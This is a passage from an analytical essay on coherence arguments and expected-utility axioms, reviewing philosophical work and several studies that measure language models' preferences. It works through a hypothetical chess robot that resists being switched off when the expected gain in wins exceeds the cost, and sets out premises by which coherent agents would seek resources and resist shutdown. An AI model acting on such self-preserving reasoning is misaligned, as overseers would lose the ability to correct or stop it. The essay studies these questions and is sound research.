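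Behaviour that looks inconsistent can still maximise a utility function, even if outcomes are described as snapshots of the world at a single moment, which leave out how it got there. Richard Ngo's *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) explains that this is because the world is never in quite the same state twice. A traveller who returns to San Francisco is slightly older, perhaps sunburned, and remembers the journey. If you refuse an ice cream and accept the same offer a second later, we would normally call that inconsistent. Strictly speaking, though, the second offer was of an ice cream plus the memory of having refused one. We ignore that difference because it doesn't matter to us, but the axioms allow an agent to care enormously about it.

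To limit redescription, the philosopher John Broome proposed that we treat two outcomes as different only if the difference justifies preferring one to the other. In his example, Maurice prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountaineering frightens him, and staying at home to Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home because he thinks staying would be cowardly. Staying at home is cowardly only if the alternative was mountaineering. If avoiding cowardice is a good reason for a preference, staying at home counts as two different outcomes, depending on what Maurice turned down, and his preferences contain no cycle. The fruit trader would need a similar reason for wanting a banana at one time and a carrot at the next.

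Broome's proposal gives the axioms some content, but only if we add a view about which preferences are justified. That is awkward for anyone who wanted the axioms to test consistency, as logic does, without asking whether the preferences are reasonable. The proposal is even less useful for forecasting, because an AI might care about differences that we think don't justify a preference, and we would have to know that before we could tell whether its preferences were cyclical.

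### Outcomes that include what might have happened

Some preferences depend on what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. For example, a doctor may think it worse to kill a patient with an experimental drug than to withhold the drug from a patient who dies but would have been saved by it. In *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) ask whether such preferences can satisfy the axioms.

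They start from an objection by the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil. Suppose you have to play Russian roulette with one of two guns. One kills you with probability 1/6 and the other with probability 1/7. You get one point if you pick the first gun and survive when the second would have killed you. You get only half a point if you pick the second gun and survive when the first would have killed you, and nothing in any other case. If the two guns' results are independent, the expected scores are

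first gun: 5/6 × 1/7 × 1 = 5/42

second gun: 6/7 × 1/6 × ½ = 3/42.

These utilities therefore imply that you should pick the gun that is more likely to kill you. Gelman and Mikhaeil concluded that such utilities violate the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. They are right if living and dying are the only outcomes and you would rather live, because independence then requires you to prefer the larger chance of living.

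But the same numbers look more reasonable in a courtroom. Suppose a judge can either release defendants without bail before trial or impose cash bail, and 5/6 of them will avoid rearrest if released without bail, compared with 6/7 if they have to pay it. Assuming independence again, bail would prevent a rearrest in about 14% of cases and cause one in about 12%. A judge who gives the rearrests bail causes twice as much weight as those it prevents will release defendants without bail, even though slightly more of them will be rearrested.

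Koch and colleagues prove that preferences like the judge's satisfy all of the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms if we define outcomes more fully. Each outcome has to specify which option the judge chose, what happened, and what would have happened under the other option. If we look only at what actually happened, the same preferences can violate the axioms, and transitivity can fail if the value of a result depends on which alternatives were on offer. (The paper explains Allais-type choices in a similar way, by letting utility depend on regret.)

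We can never observe what would have happened to the same person under the other option. An AI medical adviser that was especially averse to causing harm could therefore seem to violate the axioms, and someone with only a record of its patients' results couldn't tell whether it really did.

### Utilities over final states

The triviality result depends on allowing any utility function, so the obvious remedy is to restrict which ones are allowed. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), by John Wentworth and David Lorell, does this by assuming that the agent cares only about the state of the world at some final time. The agent takes an action at each step, and each action leads to a definite next state.

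Under this restriction, some policies can be optimal only if the agent is indifferent among all final states. Suppose a robot can stay in its room or move to any other room every minute until the building closes, and only its final room matters. Suppose also that it always stays where it is. If it starts in the red room, it ends there although it could have gone to the blue room, so if its policy is optimal, red must be at least as good as blue. If it starts in the blue room, blue must be at least as good as red for the same reason, and this argument applies to every pair of rooms. So if we know that a robot cares which room it ends up in, we can predict that it won't follow this policy.

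This is a real prediction, but it depends on both parts of the restriction. If the final state includes a record of where the robot started, then "in the red room, having started there" differs from "in the red room, having started in the blue one". Staying put is then optimal again if ending where it started has a utility of 1 and everything else has a utility of 0. Staying put is also optimal if the robot gets a point for every minute it doesn't move. The related essay *Coherence of Caches and Agents* makes the general point that utilities over short-term outcomes can justify any way of valuing states.

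The restriction also excludes some sensible goals. Ngo imagines an author who wants at least one person to read her book every year for a thousand years. The state of the world in the final year may not show whether she succeeded, because the records may be missing or false. He also gives Shah's example of a musician who wants to play a whole song and wouldn't be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing he had played the rest. People who care about keeping promises or avoiding certain kinds of action also care about more than how things end up.

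A less strict approach gives every state a value and adds these values up over time, as most work on reinforcement learning does, but it still can't represent some preferences. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an agent that will walk along a cliff forever, on a low, middle or high path. Staying on the low path has a utility of 100, the middle path 0, and the high path 50. The agent can jump down a level but can't climb back up, and the paper gives utilities to several walks that include jumps. None of these utilities seems irrational, but no model with a fixed discount rate and one state per path can reproduce them all. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues set out to specify exactly which goals an agent can pursue by maximizing a running total of rewards.

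Ngo considered a version of this restriction that requires the agent's choices to fit fixed values for states. He saw no compelling argument that highly optimized agents would care about states rather than whole histories, and he thought that humans more plausibly care about histories. He concluded that we should stop using formal coherence to predict real-world behaviour and talk about goals instead, while accepting that the idea of a goal is partly subjective. He later said he was no longer confident in the two definitions of coherence he had used but stood by the broad argument.

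### The same chess player under two restrictions

Omohundro predicted that a chess-playing robot would resist anyone who tried to switch it off. This prediction depends on which utility functions we allow. Suppose we have watched such a robot play strong moves throughout a tournament, and consider two restrictions on its utility function that are consistent with what we saw.

The first utility function is the number of games the robot ever wins, anywhere. The second is 1 if every move the robot makes is the best it can find in the time allowed, and 0 otherwise.

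| Situation | Utility is the number of games won | Utility depends on following the rule |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary game | It plays strong moves | It plays strong moves |
| A hopelessly drawn game, with beginners waiting to play | It resigns so that it can beat the beginners | It plays on |
| An offer of a second board to play on | It accepts if this will bring more wins | It is indifferent |
| Someone is about to switch it off | It resists if the likely gain in wins exceeds the cost | It is indifferent |

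Suppose the robot expects to win 1,000 more games if it stays on. If it struggles with its owner, it has a one-in-ten chance of staying on, and otherwise it wins no more games. If it cooperates, the owner will let it finish one last game, which it will certainly win. Under the first restriction, struggling is worth 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 and cooperating is worth 1, so the robot struggles. Under the second, the robot follows the rule perfectly whether it makes a million more moves or none, so it is indifferent between staying on and being switched off. It might still struggle, since expected utility theory permits either choice, but it wouldn't accept even a tiny risk of playing a bad move in order to stay on.

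Small changes to the utility function can reverse these predictions. If the robot got a point for every good move, it would have a reason to stay on so that it could make more moves. (For the same reason, Shah's construction, which awards a point at each step, works only if the agent can't change how many steps it gets.) If the robot's utility were the number of games it won today, and it had finished playing for the day, it would have no reason to resist being turned off.

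The predictions also depend on what the robot believes. A robot that wants to win as many games as possible might let its owner switch it off because it believes the switch will make it a grandmaster. Bales points out that if we allow an agent to have any beliefs, then even restricting its utilities won't rule out any behaviour. He suggests assuming that advanced AI systems will be fairly well calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 70% of the things they consider 70% likely will turn out to be true. This is plausible for a capable system, but the axioms don't require it.

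### From coherence to seeking resources

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley notes that authors who use coherence arguments typically go on to suggest that coherent agents will probably seek power and resources and resist being shut down. Written out in full, the reasoning needs something like these premises:

1. The agent is coherent.

2. Its utility depends on what happens in the world, over a long time or a large area, and it nearly always has more to gain.

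3. Having more resources, or staying switched on, would help it by more than it would cost.

4. Its beliefs are accurate enough for it to realize this, and it is able to act on them.

The axioms concern only the first of these, and Omohundro didn't try to derive the second from them. Shah points out that *The Basic AI Drives* defines an artificial intelligence as a system that has goals and tries to accomplish them by acting in the world. Omohundro then argues that such a system will come to maximize expected utility and protect its utility function. Starting from that definition is legitimate, but it can't show that an AI will have such goals.

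Shah makes a similar point about the fear that a slightly wrong utility function would lead to catastrophe. If a function gives 1 to some histories and 0 to the others, and we mistakenly give 1 to a history in which Shah stubs his toe, the function is slightly wrong, but the worst result is that he stubs his toe. The fear makes more sense if the agent pursues a broad goal and we are wrong about something important in it, such as whether people care if their experiences are real.

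Bales suggests two ways to defend something like the second premise. One is to study current AI techniques, on the assumption that developers will use their descendants to build more advanced systems. The other is to argue that AI agents will have relatively simple utility functions, perhaps because these take less computation to use. Shah also expects an agent that explicitly represents a utility function to pursue goals most of the time, since the function would have to be fairly simple. But simplicity alone doesn't show that an agent will pursue goals, because "twitch constantly" is simple too. Simplicity is a better guide when combined with evidence of what the agent can do. If an agent finds its way around obstacles nobody planned for, a utility function over results will usually describe its behaviour much more simply than a list of its actions would.

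Training is probably the best reason to expect agents to have utilities over results. If developers score an agent by whether its software works or its customer arrives in the right city, training will tend to remove policies that waste effort going in circles, even though some utility function over histories would fit those policies. But this supports the second premise only for the results that developers score. An agent scored at the end of each task may care about nothing after that, or it may develop longer-term goals that happen to help with the tasks.

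A reader of *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* objected that people switch between two claims. The first, which is hard to dispute, is that we can represent an AI as maximizing some utility function. The second is that the AI will maximize one of the much smaller set of utility functions that would make it dangerous. The reader asked why we should expect developers to pick one of those. Arguments about training and simplicity are attempts to answer this question, and they don't depend on the four axioms.

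### Whether coherence leads towards goals

Grace calls an agent goal-directed if it consistently does whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. She accepts that any behaviour fits some utility function, but disagrees with Shah about what follows from this. She argues from the pressure towards coherence, which she illustrated with Assistant-Bot, an agent that wasted money by pursuing its goals inconsistently. An agent that wastes less will get more of what it already wanted, so it will look more like an agent with goals. It is unlikely to end up with a utility function that its old behaviour already satisfied perfectly, because its existing preferences give it no reason to adopt one.

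In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019), Ronny Fernandez agrees that every object in the universe maximizes some utility function, but points out that this is rarely a good way to model an object. He argues that if it is a good idea for you to model something as an expected utility maximizer, its behaviour will seem goal-directed to you. To write down the twitching robot's utility function, you have to know all of its movements already, so the function can't help you predict them. But if you know that a chess program is trying to win, you can predict, without knowing any of its moves, that it will probably beat you.

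On this view, we learn something when we find that a *short* description of an agent's utilities predicts its behaviour in new situations. Satisfying the axioms doesn't guarantee that such a description exists. Ngo raised a related problem in a comment on Grace's essay, arguing that maximizing utility is less well defined for real agents than it appears from the theorems. Even to say that Assistant-Bot wastes money, we have to decide that it cares about money and gym access rather than the particular sequence of memberships it bought.

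Grace can reasonably answer that Assistant-Bot's own preferences determine what counts as waste, even if we cannot work out what they are. But this limits her argument to agents that already want some outcomes and pursue them inconsistently. The twitching robot and the chess robot that only cares about following its rule waste nothing by their own standards, so the pressure Grace describes would not give either of them a new goal.

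## Checking language models against the axioms

Grace's argument applies only to agents that already want some outcomes more than others. People disagree about whether language models want anything, but researchers can still offer a model pairs of outcomes, record its choices and check whether a utility function fits them. Early experiments used narrow sets of choices, such as a few ways to allocate a budget. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 models on a much wider range of outcomes and concluded that value systems had already emerged in them. The results of four studies from 2026 on related questions seem to conflict, partly because tests named after the axioms often measure something else.

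### From answers to utilities

The procedure has five steps, and each relies on an assumption.

1. Choose the outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues used 500 short descriptions, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". This assumes that a model can have preferences about events described in so little detail, including some that can't happen to it.

2. Ask the model to choose between two outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and told the model to reply with only "A" or "B". They usually put each question ten times, and they presented each pair in both orders. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they asked about a sample, concentrating on outcomes that were hard to rank. This step assumes that the model has a preference to report.

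3. Fit a random-utility model, which turns the frequencies of the choices into a utility for each outcome. This assumes that when the model contradicts itself, the cause is random noise around stable utilities.

4. Use those utilities to predict choices left out of the fit. The usual score counts a prediction as correct if the model chose the predicted option more often than the other one. A 51% majority therefore counts as much as a 99% majority.

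5. Test the axioms. This assumes that the test captures what the axiom requires.

In a random-utility model, the utility of each outcome varies a little from one choice to the next, and the agent picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed a version in 1927 in which the variation follows a bell curve. If outcome x has an average utility of μx and a variance of σx², and likewise for y, then the chance of choosing x over y is

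P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. Suppose an apartment has an average utility of 1 and a variance of 0.64, and a kayak has an average of 0 and a variance of 0.36. The model should then choose the apartment in Φ(1), or 84%, of trials. Mazeika and colleagues used this version and gave every outcome its own variance.

The Bradley-Terry model is simpler. Each outcome gets a single score θ, and

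P(x over y) = e^θx / (e^θx + e^θy).

In the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of choosing one outcome over another depends only on the difference between their scores, so the model cannot treat some outcomes as noisier than others. If a language model chooses outcome 1 over outcome 2 in 70% of trials and outcome 2 over outcome 3 in 70%, the odds are 7 to 3 each time. Multiplying them gives predicted odds of 49 to 9 for outcome 1 over outcome 3, or a probability of about 84%.

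Both methods measure the size of a utility gap by how reliably the model picks the better option, whereas the standard gamble measures it by the odds the agent will accept. The two scales need not match. For example, Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's utility for saving lives rises roughly with the logarithm of the number saved. If the same utilities also determined its choices between lotteries, it would be indifferent between saving 32 people for certain and a gamble with a 50% chance of saving 1,000 people and a 50% chance of saving one. But the curve might only mean that GPT-4o answers less reliably when both numbers are large. Testing this requires offering it lotteries.

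### What a forced choice hides

When a model has to answer "A" or "B", it can't report that it has no preference. Mazeika and colleagues found that models in this position often give the same letter whichever outcome it stands for. On pairs without a clear favourite, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". Averaging over both orders turns this habit into a 50–50 split, which the researchers interpret as indifference. They note that the averaged data better predict the models' other choices.

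The better predictions are a good reason to average, but a model with a preferential gap would also split 50–50. *Utility Engineering* mentions such gaps when it introduces preferences, but fitting a utility to every outcome rules them out. Sweetening one option would help to distinguish a gap from indifference. Suppose a model splits 50–50 between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album, and chooses the egg with a dollar over the egg alone 95% of the time. If it is indifferent between the egg and the album, and all outcomes are equally noisy, it should also choose the egg with a dollar over the album 95% of the time. If it has a gap, it may still split 50–50 between the egg with a dollar and the album.

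Adding "Indifferent" to the answer options doesn't solve the problem, because a model may choose it when it can't decide how the other options compare. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) print the reasoning that one small model, Qwen3 8B, produced when choosing between $105 tomorrow and $100 today. The model repeatedly wrote that it couldn't settle the question without knowing the interest rate, and then answered "Indifferent". If it were indifferent, raising the $105 to $106 should have been enough to make it wait, but its reasoning gives no grounds to expect that.

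How a study handles replies that choose neither option also matters. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, counted each such reply as half a vote for each option. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, discarded them. A refusal to choose might be the clearest sign of a preferential gap, but the first method records it as indifference and the second removes it.

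### How well one utility function fits

Mazeika and colleagues compared models with very different scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The largest were 2024 models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. Utilities predicted the choices of the more capable models more accurately. For GPT-4o and its smaller version, the utilities also correlated strongly when the researchers asked the question in seven languages, rephrased it, added typing errors or changed the option labels.

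The chance that a model's sampled preferences among three outcomes formed a cycle also fell, to below 1% for the largest models. A model that answered at random would produce a cycle 25% of the time, since two of the eight possible patterns of answers are cycles. The low rate is strong evidence of an ordering. However, 500 outcomes make over 20 million sets of three, so a rate just below 1% would still mean about 200,000 cycles. Many of these may involve outcomes between which the model has only a weak preference, and a trader could make little money from those cycles.

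The evidence for completeness is weaker. Mazeika and colleagues measured how decisively each model chose, and found that larger models split their answers less evenly. But completeness allows indifference, so an agent that was indifferent among all 500 outcomes would have complete preferences and get the lowest possible score for decisiveness. The researchers call their measure a proxy and acknowledge that decisive answers could be arranged at random. They also call preferences "coherent" if they are complete and transitive, which is a weaker condition than satisfying all four axioms.

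"Utility Engineering" tested whether language models maximize expected utility by asking them to compare lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing. It fitted a utility to each lottery directly and compared it with the probability-weighted average of the prizes' utilities. The two numbers were closer in more capable models, even when the model had to work out the probabilities itself. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was roughly the average of the utilities of particular candidates winning.

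If the two numbers matched exactly for every lottery, the ranking by average utility would satisfy independence. But the average error can be small even if there are systematic exceptions. Someone who makes the Allais choices might value most lotteries at close to their expected utility and depart from it only when one option is certain. A coherent model could also fail this test if its noise made the utilities from step 3 differ from the ones that govern its choices among lotteries.

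Zhou and Ackerman repeated the measurement with seven newer models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. They fitted separate utilities in four domains: saving people of various religions, saving animals of various species, saving people of various countries, and political policies. They held out 5% of the pairs in each domain. The utilities predicted the held-out choices with a mean accuracy of 0.944, and accuracy ranged from 0.889 to 1.000 across the 28 combinations of model and domain.

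Three of these domains make the task easier. Like the sums of money in the Stanford experiment, numbers of lives have an obvious order, and the models almost always ranked saving more members of a group above saving fewer. The policies are a better test because they have no such order. Mean accuracy on them was still 0.921.

### One ranking or several

A high score for predicting choices doesn't show that one utility function plus noise explains them. Suppose a model makes these choices:

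| Choice | Share of trials |
|---|---|
| 1 over 2 | 70% |
| 2 over 3 | 70% |
| 1 over 3 | 60% |

Suppose a model chooses option 1 over option 2 in 70% of trials, option 1 over option 3 in 60%, and option 2 over option 3 in a smaller majority. The ranking 1, 2, 3 predicts every majority choice, so its accuracy is 100%, and the majority choices contain no cycle. But the model violates strong stochastic transitivity. This condition requires that if x is chosen over y and y over z at least half the time, x is chosen over z at least as often as the larger of those two shares. The model should therefore choose option 1 over option 3 in at least 70% of trials, and it falls short by 10 percentage points.

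Any single ranking with noise satisfies this condition if the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every outcome. Chawla and colleagues used it to test seven open-weight models, with 7 to 35 billion parameters, on four sets of 50 items. The models had to say which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice, which of two US cities had more people, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. The last two tasks concern beliefs about facts, so a cycle there is an inconsistency in the model's beliefs and need not involve its preferences. The researchers asked about every pair in both orders, using four versions of the instructions and random letters as labels.

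Sampling error alone will produce some violations, so they estimated how many to expect:

1. For each item, they calculated the average share of comparisons it won.

2. They assumed that the chance of choosing one item over another depends only on the difference between their averages, and fitted the best rising curve without assuming a particular shape.

3. They simulated 1,000 sets of answers from this curve and calculated the average shortfall from strong stochastic transitivity in each.

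4. They compared the shortfall in the real answers with the simulated ones.

The real shortfall was significantly larger in nearly every case when all the answers were pooled, and for every model and dataset when each version of the instructions and each order were analysed separately. Changes in wording and position therefore can't fully explain the shortfall.

The average excess over sets of three items was 9.2 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the runaway-car dilemmas, but only 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations. With so many answers, a test can detect departures from a single ranking even when they would make almost no difference to predictions.

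The test that Chawla and colleagues describe as covering Thurstone's model doesn't cover the version that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, in which some outcomes are noisier than others. Suppose outcomes 1, 2 and 3 have average utilities of 2, 0 and −1, with variances of 1, 1 and 25. Then outcome 1 beats outcome 2 in 92% of trials and 2 beats 3 in 58%, but 1 beats 3 in only 72%. This violates strong stochastic transitivity, even though the outcomes have a single ranking and the noise is independent.

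The version of the model with separate variances can't produce the pattern of 70%, 70% and 60%, because it can't make the share for 1 over 3 lower than both of the other shares. It also can't produce a cycle of majority choices. Chawla and colleagues found such a cycle in the answers of OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS 20B, which chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

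Their own explanation is that a model contains several rankings, each of them transitive, and uses one or another for each answer. A model would produce the percentages in the table if it used these rankings:

| Ranking | Share of trials |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 60% |
| 3, 2, 1 | 20% |
| 2, 3, 1 | 10% |
| 3, 1, 2 | 10% |

This resembles the board of Alice, Bob and Carol, except that the directors take turns deciding instead of voting. Chawla and colleagues fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley-Terry rankings, with an added chance that the model answers at random. In most cases, the mixture predicted pairs left out of the fit at least as well as a single ranking did, and the largest gains were on the dilemmas and the half-lives. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th largest US city, third in two of its rankings and 41st in the one it used most.

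The mixture doesn't explain every violation. One ranking, which consistently favored protecting children and pregnant women, was enough to describe how Google's Gemma 4 31B answered the dilemmas, but its answers still violated strong stochastic transitivity by about 3 points more than the simulations did. The researchers acknowledge that they can't distinguish a mixture from noise that is correlated between items, and that they have no independent evidence that the rankings exist inside the models.

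Preferential gaps are another possible cause. The model that chooses the egg with a dollar over the egg 95% of the time, but chooses the album over either version of the egg 50% of the time, also violates strong stochastic transitivity. We therefore can't tell from the violations whether a model has several complete rankings, one ranking with uneven noise, or one incomplete set of preferences.

### Tests of individual axioms

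Tak and colleagues tested models on completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence, and scored them by the share of their decisions that satisfied the axioms. Across several model families and sizes, models that reason in writing before they answer scored consistently higher than models that answer at once. They conclude that economists shouldn't estimate utilities for models that answer at once, because those models often fail basic consistency requirements.

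Some of the tests gave the model a clear goal, and others left it to judge for itself. A high score on the first kind shows that a model can pursue a goal it is given, but not whether it has preferences of its own. Combining the axioms into one score also makes the result less informative for the coherence argument, because an agent with preferential gaps violates completeness but might still score well by satisfying the other three axioms.

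With reasoning switched on, the small model Qwen3 4B chose between gambles and sure payments almost exactly by their expected value in dollars. For example, it would take a 10% chance of $100 over a certain $5. When the researchers told it to act as if it were afraid, it almost never gambled. Yet such prompts lowered compliance with the axioms only modestly. So even a model that nearly satisfied the axioms under every prompt might have a different utility function under each.

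The unfrightened model also strongly preferred a gamble with a known 50% chance of winning to one with unknown odds. This resembles the choices in Ellsberg's urn experiments, which conflict with Savage's axioms. A single such choice doesn't violate the axioms, because the model might assign the unknown gamble a chance of winning below 50%. To violate them, it would have to avoid the unknown odds both when betting on an event and when betting against it.

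In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to choose between investments. One option might offer an expected return of 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and the other 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. The models had to answer with a single token (a word or part of a word), so they could not reason in writing first.

This design lets researchers look behind the answer. Before a model writes a token, it computes a score for every token it could write. If the scores for "A" and "B" are uA and uB, the odds of choosing A are

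P(A) / P(B) = e^((uA − uB)/τ),

where τ is the temperature, a setting that makes the answers more random as it rises. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the scores divided by τ. Buchanan and Foster could read the scores directly in open-weight models, and they estimated them from repeated answers in the others.

The formula holds for every model and every question, since it describes how the software picks a token. It therefore gives a utility for each option on a given menu, but this doesn't necessarily reflect a stable preference, which would require an investment to keep the same score relative to the others when the menu changes. Buchanan and Foster found that moving an option to a different position could change its score. Adding a third investment that was worse in every respect than one of the original two could change how strongly the model favoured one of those two over the other.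 These effects usually did not change the order of the options, and mattered mostly when the model was close to indifferent.

The models did almost perfectly on tests of transitivity and continuity, and they rejected investments that were worse in every respect. But some of the tests don't test the axioms they are named after.

| Axiom | What it requires | Test by Mazeika and colleagues | Test by Buchanan and Foster |
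|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | No preferential gaps | How decisively the model chooses | Whether the reply is one of the options on the menu |
| Transitivity | If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C | How often three outcomes form a cycle | Whether the model ranks investments consistently |
| Independence | Mixing the same lottery into two options doesn't change which is better | Whether a lottery's utility matches the average for its prizes | None |
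| Continuity | A small enough risk of the worst outcome is worth running | None: every outcome gets a finite utility | Whether choices change smoothly with risk and return |

Buchanan and Foster test the independence of irrelevant alternatives, but this condition concerns adding a third option to the menu, not mixing the same lottery into both options. A model could ignore extra options on the menu and still make the Allais choices.

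All twelve models were averse to risk, to different degrees, whereas Qwen3 4B was almost neutral when it reasoned. The models and tasks differ, so the contrast may have several causes. But it is a reason not to assume that utilities estimated from a model's one-word answers also describe that model when it works through a problem.

### Do the preferences motivate anything?

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether the utilities they measured predict what models choose when the models can answer freely. For example, they asked which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest measured utility more than 60% of the time. These questions allow more than an "A" or "B" answer, but they still test what a model says it would choose.

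Zhou and Ackerman tested whether a model would work harder for an outcome it ranks highly. They had their seven models write essays, grant proposal abstracts and technical incident reports, and translate Chinese passages into English. They told each model that its entry was in a competition, and that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if it won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. Three other language models, which weren't told about the outcomes, judged the two entries and could declare a tie.

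The entries written for high-utility outcomes won 51.2% of the comparisons in which the judges picked a winner, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.7% to 53.6%. The judges picked no winner in more than half of the 8,400 comparisons. By task, the figures were 50.2% for essays, 53.8% for grant abstracts, 52.7% for incident reports and 47.9% for translations. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage.

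Perhaps the models couldn't write any better, or the judges couldn't tell. The researchers tested this by changing other parts of the instructions.

| Comparison | Share won by the first version |
|---|---|
| High-utility outcome against low-utility outcome | 51.2% |
| High-utility outcome against a neutral good cause | 48.6% |
| Plea to make a great effort against no plea | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer against "You are a skilled" writer | 61.2% |
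| Harmful cause against no cause | 40.5% |

A direct plea for effort reliably improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations. For example, it made incident reports about 66 words longer and their proposals for action more concrete. Offering a high-utility outcome produced no such pattern. A larger difference in utility between the two outcomes didn't help, nor did letting the models reason before writing their essays.

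If better writing has no downside for the agent, a coherent agent should do its best in both versions, since saving one person is still better than saving nobody. This would explain why high and low outcomes led to equally good work, but not why a plea for effort made a difference, because the models would already have been doing their best.

So if the measured utilities are the models' real motives, something else must have interfered. The models might not have believed in the sponsor, or might not have expected better writing to improve the chance of winning. The harmful causes did affect their work, which suggests that they took some notice of what the prize was for. However, Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that models had probably been trained not to assist, and a model could respond to the mention of such a cause without weighing any outcomes.

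The simplest explanation is that the utilities describe how these models answer questions about outcomes and have little influence on how well they write. Zhou and Ackerman draw roughly this conclusion, but they didn't test the most capable models of the time, and they say preferences might motivate models in other settings. They also cite work by Katarina Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks.

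### From questions to long tasks

Most of this evidence bears on the measurement reading. The held-out predictions of Mazeika and colleagues and of Zhou and Ackerman support using a utility scale to summarize and predict a model's answers to similar questions. The results of Chawla and colleagues and of Buchanan and Foster limit that use because one scale can miss differences between answers or change with the options offered. Tak and colleagues treat the axioms as a standard of rationality, so their study is closest to the prescription reading, but it measures compliance and gives no reason why a model ought to comply.

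On the interpretive form of the definition reading, an agent's desires are whatever makes the best sense of all its behaviour, so the essays in the incentive experiment count as evidence about a model's desires, along with its answers. Someone interpreting these seven models would have to explain why a model that ranks saving 1,000 people so highly writes no better when their lives supposedly depend on the essay.

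None of the five studies directly tests the prediction that advanced AI agents will be coherent. An agent working on a long task makes many choices that affect each other, and it can remember the earlier ones. Mazeika and colleagues came closest to testing this situation when they inserted their questions into long records of software engineering work. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini hardly changed as the record grew. But the record was unrelated to the questions, and the answers had no consequences for the models.

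Better evidence would come from choices that matter to the task. Suppose an agent has a budget and a deadline for building a website, and can repeatedly pay to save time. If it pays $50 to save an hour on Monday but refuses to pay $10 to save an equally useful hour on Tuesday, it is wasting money or time. A hospital administrator with no consistent price for a life makes a similar mistake. Researchers could estimate the agent's price for an hour from the first half of the task, use it to predict the agent's choices in the second half, and then test the same price on a different task.

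Chawla and colleagues put each comparison to the model separately, so their results don't show whether a model keeps to one ranking throughout a task. A model might pick a ranking at the start and follow it to the end, in which case each run would look consistent even though different runs disagreed. Or it might switch rankings from one decision to the next and undo something it had already paid for. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by repeating the same choices within a run and across many runs.

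Delays could cause a similar problem. Mazeika and colleagues gave GPT-4o choices between $1,000 now and a different sum up to five years later, and found that it discounted later rewards steeply at first and then more gradually. An agent that always discounted this way might plan to wait for a larger reward, then take a smaller one when it became available. Answers given at a single moment can't show whether an agent would switch like this. To find out, researchers would have to let the time pass, or at least have the agent work through the intervening steps.

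Testing for preferential gaps requires trades. Researchers could give one group of agents the egg, offer to swap it for the album, and later offer the egg in exchange for the album and a dollar. A second group would start with the album and get only the last offer. If agents in the second group often accepted it and agents in the first group refused, that would be evidence of gaps combined with a memory of what they had turned down, as in Thornley's policy. If agents in the first group often accepted both offers, the money pump would have worked. To test for independence, researchers could offer a swap before a die roll and another after it, as Gustafsson's trader does, and see whether the agent pays to reverse its decision.

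Even an agent that passed all these tests might only be carrying out its instructions well. A travel agent acts as if it maximized savings when one customer asks for the cheapest flight, and as if it maximized comfort when the next asks for the most comfortable one. To learn about the agent's own preferences, researchers would have to vary the instructions and look for choices that stay the same, especially where the instructions leave the decision open.

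## Deciding whether to build agents that satisfy the axioms

Developers decide how to train their agents, so they can ask whether they want agents that satisfy the axioms. The axioms then become advice to a designer, whose concerns differ from the agent's. For example, a designer might accept an agent that sometimes wastes money if people can reliably switch it off.

### The case for coherent agents

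A coherent agent is immune to money pumps without having to remember what it has turned down or stick to old plans. Developers can also write its goals down as one utility function and check them. If a delivery agent treats an hour's delay as equal to losing £20, it will pay £15 for a courier who saves an hour, and its developers can decide whether they agree with that trade-off. If the agent had preferential gaps, the developers would also have to specify what it does when it has no preference.

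Existing methods also favour a single objective. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers fit a score to people's judgments of which responses are better, then train a model to produce high-scoring responses. They think a single score is reasonable for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people can usually say how much quality is worth to them.

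A coherent agent can have a reason to let people stop it. Suppose a robot wants whatever its owner wants but isn't sure what that is. It is considering an action with a 60% chance of being worth 10 to her and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the robot asks first, and she blocks the action whenever it is bad, asking is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. Even if she gives the wrong answer 30% of the time, asking is worth 0.6 × 0.7 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.3 × 10 = 3. But if the robot were certain that the action was good, acting would be worth 10 and asking only 7, because she would wrongly block the action 30% of the time.

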